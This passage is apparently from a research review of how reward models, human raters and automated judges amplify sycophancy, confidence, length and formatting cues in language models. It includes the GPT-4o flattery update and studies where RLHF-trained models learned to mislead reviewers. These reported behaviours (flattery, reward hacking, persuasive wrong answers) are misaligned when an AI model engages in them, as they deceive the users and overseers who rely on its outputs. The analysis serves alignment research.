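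For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result is simpler. If a share α of the base model's answers agree with the false belief and the rest correct it, the share that agree changes by

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

where each *m* is the average of *e*<sup>γ*r*</sup> within that group. Agreement increases if *m*<sub>agree</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>correct</sub>.

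Suppose 30% of the base model's answers agree with the false belief, and each of these earns one more unit of reward than any correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*<sup>γ</sup>. The table also shows a model that has learned the truth and agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time.

| Agreement before training | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
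| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

The second model changes little at first because α(1 − α) is about 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the first. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the truth effectively eliminates the increase. That holds for weak or moderate training, but training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in both rows, so strong enough training would make even the second model agree most of the time.

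When training is weak, only average rewards matter. The share of agreeing answers then changes by about γα(1 − α) times the *mean reward gap*, which is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. In the first example, a training strength of 0.1 raises the share by about 2 percentage points.

Stronger training gives more weight to rare answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose agreeing answers still get a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections get 0 and the other 1% are good enough to get 4. Agreement still has the higher average reward, and at a training strength of 1 its share of answers rises from 30% to 43%. At a strength of 2 its share falls to 9%, because the few excellent corrections now get much more weight. Similarly, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can make agreement rise even when corrections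 have the higher average. A developer who checks only average rewards could therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, to pick the highest-scoring of *N* answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes a trait's average by

$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where *U* is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters here, so a tiny reward gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. If every agreeing answer narrowly outscores every correction, agreement rises from 30% to 51% with two draws, 76% with four and 97% with ten. If an agreeing answer outscores a correction only three times in four, two draws raise agreement to about 40%. Someone who draws more answers to be safer can end up with more mimics.

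### From labellers' choices to a reward gap

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers where a labeller has chosen the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the first. The one-unit gap in the example above means that labellers prefer the agreeing answer about 73% of the time.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can directly reveal a preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues define the labellers' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds across such pairs:

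$$B_{\text{labeller}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correction preferred})}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers correctly and there is enough data, this bias equals the mean reward gap. If the reward model fits imperfectly, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large enough relative to the errors. Suppose all preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average. A bias above 0.22, which corresponds to labellers preferring agreement about 56% of the time, then guarantees a positive gap.

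Because the bias is an average of log-odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10% win only 1%, labellers prefer agreement 54% of the time. Yet the average reward for agreement is slightly lower than for correction. Labellers' strong rejection of the worst flattery could therefore offset their mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

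Labellers might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make reward models more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. If so, developers could reduce the bias by having someone else judge the answers, but the paper does not test this.

Researchers disagree about how strongly labellers favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of answers to predict which answers labellers preferred in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, all else being equal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers in three datasets were, and found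 a weaker preference for agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. A 59% win rate corresponds roughly to a reward gap of 0.36. That gap would raise agreement from 30% to 38% at a training strength of 1 and to 47% at a strength of 2, so even a weak preference could matter after strong training.

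However, these figures include many cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Results for the harmful cases vary by dataset. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, labellers preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say labellers generally like flattery. They also point out that labellers who correctly reward agreement with valid claims may still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. Agreement is a useful cue when most users are right, but the reward model may keep rewarding it when they are wrong.

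Using AI judges instead of people does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong about the facts. The researchers then trained a small Llama model under instructions that emphasised each value and, separately, its opposite. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points higher in the models trained to express the values than in those trained to express the opposites. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000, when agreement was higher for all 20 values.

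The selection formula predicts this when a reward slightly favours agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to produce the effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions. Even with the deliberately chosen values, the effect was modest, with inappropriate agreement averaging 39.9% in one group and 36.9% in the other.

### Testing the prediction

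Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with false beliefs, using factual questions from benchmarks including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Some prompts included a tentative wrong answer from the user, while in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

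On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward than the corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the corrections received the higher average reward, so the formula predicts that weak training would reduce agreement there. Whether sycophancy increases overall depends on the number and size of the reward gaps and on how often the base model already agrees.

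Some of the measured gap may reflect differences in warmth, assertiveness or length rather than agreement. The two instructions could have changed these qualities too, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length. Their figure is therefore better evidence that reward models often favour sycophantic answers than that agreement itself raises the reward.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They drew answers from a different language model, which had not gone through RLHF, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. A result in this direction was likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The test does show that a gap measured on one model's answers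 can carry over to another's.

The same language model also agreed with false beliefs more often after RLHF than before it. This comparison is closer to what developers do, but it involves only one pair of models, so it cannot show how common or how large the increase usually is.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

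$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

In the first example, λ is 1, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement with false beliefs at 30%, the rate before training. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the result of ordinary training least, as measured by KL divergence. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group as ordinary training would set them, so a clear correction still becomes more likely relative to a confusing one. A developer who wanted less agreement would need a larger penalty.

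The formula requires a separate penalty for every prompt, which would take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single value that prevents agreement from increasing on average, although agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They do not train a model with either version. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a related method in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a simple probe to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and penalised answers that showed them, which reduced sycophancy in several open-source language models.

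In theory the penalty does no harm when the user is right, because it applies only to false beliefs. But the developer has to identify those beliefs, and an overseer who could do that reliably would have much less need of cues. Suppose the developer instead penalises all agreement by one unit, and the user is right on a prompt where 70% of the base model's answers agree. If the reward model gives agreement one extra unit, training would raise agreement to 86% without the penalty, but with the penalty it stays at 70%. If the reward model gives agreement no extra reward on that prompt, the penalty lowers agreement to 46% at a strength of 1.

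Making a reward model less likely to favour a user's wrong suggestions can also make it much less likely to favour correct ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found and removed the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement. They then tested multiple-choice questions on which the user suggested an answer. For one reward model, on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the removal cut how often the model favoured a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model got wrong by itself, the removal also cut how often it favoured a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

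Another reward model did worse in both respects on school mathematics. The rate at which it favoured correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while the rate for wrong ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too entangled with useful information for such a simple correction. Their method differs from Shapira and colleagues' penalty, so these figures don't measure the harm that penalty would do, but any method that cannot distinguish agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones faces a similar trade-off.

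The penalty also depends on a detector of agreement, which is itself a judge with a threshold. Agreement can be implicit, for instance when an answer accepts the user's framing without comment. Training against the detector may favour the forms of agreement that the detector misses.

### Other cues that reward models overvalue

The covariance formula applies to any trait, so a reward model that overvalues length or confidence should spread those traits too. Fein and colleagues measured several such biases in five open reward models. To test for length bias, they checked how often each reward model scored a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one, first when the correct solution was about 170 words long and then when it was padded to about 480. To test for confidence bias, they added to the correct answer a phrase saying that the writer was not entirely sure, and left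 the incorrect answer unhedged. The last column covers questions that the reward model got right until the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Prefers correct solution, short | Prefers correct solution, padded | Accuracy lost when correct answer hedges | Favours user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
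| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but scored well when the correct one was much longer. The newer models favor shorter solutions, apparently because their developers overcorrected for the earlier bias toward length. The direction of a bias can therefore change between generations, and an overseer who knows only that reward models favor long answers may watch for long wrong answers when the model in use favors short ones.

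All five reward models favoured confident answers, usually scoring a direct answer above a hedged one when both were equally wrong. A model trained on these rewards would therefore earn more reward by leaving out warnings that its answer may be wrong. This bias was fairly easy to correct, unlike the bias towards agreement. After Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates hedged from direct answers, the average loss of accuracy fell from 22.6 points to about zero, while accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at about 70%.

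Reward models can overvalue a cue even more than the people they learn from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each sampled pair. On average, the strength of these features correlated at +0.36 with one strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Overall, the preference models they tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists.

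Small imbalances in the training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers used jargon, labellers chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it because it was better in other ways, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

Style can lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes easy pairs, in which style favours the correct answer, normal pairs, in which the styles are similar, and hard pairs, in which style favours the wrong answer. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard pairs. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an unmodified reward model scored the correct answer higher in 87.6% of easy pairs, 70.0% of normal pairs and 42.0% of hard pairs. If the scores follow bell curves, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.6, 0.7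 and −0.3. For this reward model, a more appealing style raised an answer's score by about one standard deviation, which is more than the average difference between correct and incorrect answers of similar style.

### What happens to d′

Rewarding a cue lowers d′ if it strengthens the cue more in bad outputs than in good ones. Suppose the cue follows a bell curve in each group and the reward rises steadily with it. Under the selection formula, each group's average cue then rises in proportion to the group's variance, so d′ stays the same if good and bad outputs vary equally. If the standard deviation is twice as large for bad outputs, their average rises four times as much and the gap between the groups narrows.

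Bad outputs also catch up with good ones in how often they show a cue when most good outputs already show it. Suppose a model always gets the same half of all questions right. It sounds confident in 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and sounding confident earns one extra unit of reward. An overseer accepts every answer that sounds confident.

| Strength of training | Correct answers that sound confident | Wrong answers that sound confident | d′ | Accepted answers that are wrong |
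|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 36% |
| 1 | 96% | 73% | 1.14 | 43% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% | 1.00 | 47% |

In this example, the model never gives both a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, so training can make its answers sound more confident but can't correct the wrong ones. If the model sometimes got the same question right and sometimes wrong, and sounded more confident when right, rewarding confidence would also make correct answers more common. The harm a cue does therefore depends partly on whether the model already produces good answers that training can select.

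In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of discriminability caused by an attempt to correct a different bias, towards long answers. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with and without a penalty for long answers, and asked the trained models to state their confidence. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at about their original levels, even though reward models often favour confident answers. A bias in a reward model therefore doesn't always show up in a model trained against it.

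With the strongest length penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The researchers suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and so steers training towards confident answers. Sycophancy and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only those results and answer length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

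Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Such a test can give identical results whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another cue or made the trained model worse, because it does not include the answers the model will give after training. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or to choose among a model's answers, and then measuring several cues at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias cleanly.

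The length penalty also made stated confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.72 to 0.65, which means d′ fell from about 0.82 to 0.54 if confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width. Suppose an overseer relies on stated confidence, accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, and the mix of right and wrong answers is the same as on TriviaQA. Before the penalty, the best threshold captures about 24% of the gain that a perfect judge would add over accepting or rejecting everything. Afterwards, it captures about 10% and rejects about 65% of correct answers, up from 24%.

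## How often people and automated judges are fooled

A reward model's preference for a cue matters most if the trained model's answers mislead people. Wen and colleagues tested this by showing reviewers outputs from the same models before and after RLHF. Reviewers accepted many more wrong outputs after RLHF, but a later examination of the code casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

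### Reviewers before and after RLHF

In the experiment's reading task, the 35 reviewers had three minutes to check an answer against a long passage. A small Llama 2 model wrote the answers and arguments. In the programming task, a small coding model wrote Python programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its benchmark tests, about 34 on average. Reviewers did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

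Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models. The *task-specific* model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study. The *general* model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Reviewers in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program, and this reward agreed with reviewers' verdicts almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another.

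| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of all judgments that were mistaken | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The first column of figures covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The models hardly became more accurate, so the higher approval was mostly undeserved.

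The last two columns suggest that greater leniency alone does not explain why reviewers accepted more wrong outputs. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the rise in approval equals the extra right outputs accepted plus the extra wrong ones, and the rise in mistakes equals the extra wrong ones minus the extra right ones. With the general reward model, reviewers therefore accepted extra wrong answers equal to about 8.4% of all outputs, and extra right answers equal to about 1%. In programming, practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

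A lower threshold would have led reviewers to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. That did not happen, so d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, must have fallen. About half of the answers on the reading task were right, which puts d′ at roughly 0.5 before training with the general reward model and 0.1 afterwards. After training with the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

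Reviewers used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness does not explain the rise in errors. Error rates rose for most reviewers, not just a few gullible ones (71%, 76% and 90% of individuals in the three settings).

The reviewers' comments suggest some reasons for their mistakes. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained version was more consistent and its quotations were more believable. The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs, so reviewers relied on running tests instead of reading the code. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the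 first. In one case, the trained model's program got past review although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% and did not.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had reviewers judge 160 of the questions again. This time accuracy improved, and acceptance errors rose much less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because the reward did not encourage good explanations, and reviewers often said they were unsure. This suggests that the earlier reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

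### What the reward model could see

The reward models in the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story that the question was about. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll discovered this when they examined the experiment's code to build on it (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

The model in training did not see much of the story either, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could hardly do better than guess, and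 a reward model that could not check the guess had no basis for penalising it.

The selection formula predicts that when a reward cannot detect correctness, training will select for persuasiveness instead. Correctness then has almost no covariance with the reward, while convincing arguments still receive more reward than feeble ones.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They no longer found *reward hacking*, by which they mean reward rising while accuracy falls.

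In a further run, the researchers cut the story again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story does explain the gain in accuracy. But there was no reward hacking in this run, so the missing story cannot be the whole reason for the earlier reward hacking. The newer model or the instruction to reason first may also have mattered.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human reviewers, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's wrong answers were. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers could have become more persuasive even as they became rarer. They also did not retrain the programming model or rerun the setting with the task-specific reward model, although that setting had the same missing information. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions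 had been cut short, and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that reviewers found hard to read. The truncation was less severe in that task, and the reward depended on real tests, so the criticism probably applies less to the programming result.

The original authors replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that truncation is common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other information to help them. Readers had reason to take the experiment as a test of standard practice. The published figures probably overstate the effect for a developer whose reward model sees everything relevant.

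The experiment is more informative about overseers who lack the facts. Such a judge can reward answers only for seeming plausible, so training will make the model's answers seem more plausible. Users who rate a chatbot's advice are often in this position, because they may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

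OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies.

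OpenAI also had to decide whether to accept the new model, and made an acceptance error. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy evaluation that could confirm their suspicion, and it released the update because of the positive results.

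The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared because they measured thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and the training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well on such tests whether or not its replies are any better. The expert testers' impressions were more valuable than their vagueness suggested because they came from a different kind of judge. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and will block a launch over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

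This is a developer's early assessment of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how much sycophancy rose. Several things changed at once, so the episode cannot show how much the ratings contributed. But unlike Wen and colleagues' experiment, it concerns a real product trained in the usual way.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that chatbots took users' side far more often than other people did. The researchers gave 11,587 prompts of three kinds to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and used a language model to decide whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

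| Prompts | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 forum posts where the community ruled that the writer was in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal actions | no figure | 47% |

The forum is r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask others who was at fault. The 0% arises because the posts chosen were ones the community had condemned. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", appears to be in percentage points, since the gaps of 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. The percentages also leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly criticised the user. For a typical model, this left 885 replies to the requests for advice, fewer than a third of the total.

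A model could score highly here because its moral standards are more lenient than those of the forum's members, not because it defers to the user. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *ELEPHANT* by giving models each side of 1,591 conflicts. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. Most of these replies probably reflect deference, although a judge who thought neither side had behaved badly would give the same pair of answers.

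Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how people respond to such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that the forum had decided against them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation on ratings from 1 to 7.

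| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
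| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the imagined conflicts, participants rated the affirming reply higher, even though it was the bad output by the forum's standard. Judges who do this have a negative d′ on such cases, and no threshold can help them, because a stricter one would reject the better reply first. The experiment with real conflicts was closer to ordinary use, but it is harder to interpret because nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved.

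The participants did not seem to notice the flattery, and they often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies influenced their judgment just as much. A warmer, more human tone did not change the replies' influence either. Warning users that they are talking to a machine therefore seems unlikely to protect them.

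The experiments compared affirmation with criticism because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. They measured the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice, but not how much worse off a user is than someone who sought no advice. All participants were in the United States, where attitudes to apology and directness may differ from those elsewhere.

### What sways automated judges

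Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs, both to compare systems and to produce training data. The way an answer looks can affect an automated judge's verdict, even though the judge has no personal stake in the answer.

Formatting had the largest effect in tests of five judges from 2024 and 2025. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave them pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, bold type and bullet points. The judges could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. The table subtracts the share of verdicts for one kind of answer from the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

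| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Every automated judge except GPT-4o chose the markdown version of an answer in 73% to 97% of cases. Some preference for markdown might be reasonable because it can make an answer easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time. The judges' preference for length was less uniform. The judges did not fail completely, since all five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time when Soumik cut answers off partway.

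Newer judges have lost some of these biases and kept others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers had changed something that should not matter. A judge's choices sometimes differ even when the prompt is exactly the same, so the researchers subtracted those changes from the total.

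Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6% for the newer ones. Soumik found almost no such bias even in GPT-4o, but he used pairs of identical answers, where a judge can easily declare a tie. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalized it and often chose the worse answer when the better one was padded. The newer reward models that prefer short solutions show a similar reversal. An emotional tone or an added citation swayed the 2026 judges about as much as the earlier ones.

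On questions from mathematics and science, these changes had a considerable effect on accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy on original answers | Accuracy after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 81% |

The 2026 judges did no better than GPT-4o in this part of the test. However, both answers to each question reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so the figures don't measure how often these judges would accept a wrong answer. Some of the changed verdicts may have been justified, because rewriting answers in a sad or angry tone may have made them less clear. The 2026 judges also tended to distrust answers with citations, which was justified because the researchers had invented the citations.

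Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied *typed decision models*, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The eight they tested cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models but were more easily swayed. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical one's accuracy dropped from 99% to 42%, which corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 3.3 to −0.3. Adding a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, compared with 26% and 27% for the two typed decision models built on it.

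The probabilities also show that less confident verdicts are usually easier to reverse. For most cues, a change reversed 30% of the verdicts in which the judge had been less than 60% sure, but only 3% of those in which it had been more than 90% sure. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern when a cue adds a little to the overall impression, because only impressions close to the threshold can then cross it. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions that reversed even confident verdicts.

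A second automated judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. Typed decision models and language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Ants that recognise intruders as a group benefit from differences in their individual judgements, which these models mostly lack.

### From a judge's preference to a model's behaviour

These tests measure what judges reward, not whether training has made any model more emotional, better formatted or more sycophantic. Training on those rewards may or may not change a model in these ways, depending on how strong the training is, which other rewards are used and how often the model already shows the cue. For example, Lamparth and colleagues' small Llama model became more confident only when they penalised long answers.

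The same caution applies to the studies of advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate affirming replies more highly and that finished models affirm users very often. *ELEPHANT*, also by Cheng and colleagues, reports that datasets of human preferences reward socially sycophantic answers. These findings are consistent with the idea that training on ratings caused the affirmation, but neither paper's survey of models compares one model before and after such training. The models might have learned some of the habit from the text they were first trained on, or from examples of polite replies.

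Direct evidence requires comparing two versions of one model that differ only in their training, and such evidence is scarce. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but their reading results come from training with a reward model that had no access to the facts. Shapira and colleagues found more agreement with false beliefs after RLHF, but in only one pair of models. The GPT-4o update changed the rewards for a deployed model, but it also included several other changes. All three results are in the direction the amplification theorem predicts for a positive reward gap, but they are not enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

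A cue can also influence training without changing any verdict. In several of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the cue moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while the verdict stayed the same. If a developer used that probability as a reward, those shifts would carry over into training. Counting only reversed verdicts would therefore underestimate the cue's effect on the reward.

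### Sycophancy in recent models

Whether current models are very sycophantic depends mostly on the test. Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a supposed expert's confident claim that a wrong answer was correct. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, most of them only months old, for sycophancy over several turns of conversation.

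| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çelebi and colleagues | Choosing the expert's wrong answer | 4% (GPT-5) | 94% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) |
| *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* | Reversing a stance | 5.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 55.7% (Mistral 7B) |
| *FIGS* | Failing a multi-turn conversation | 26.2% (Grok 4.6) | 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

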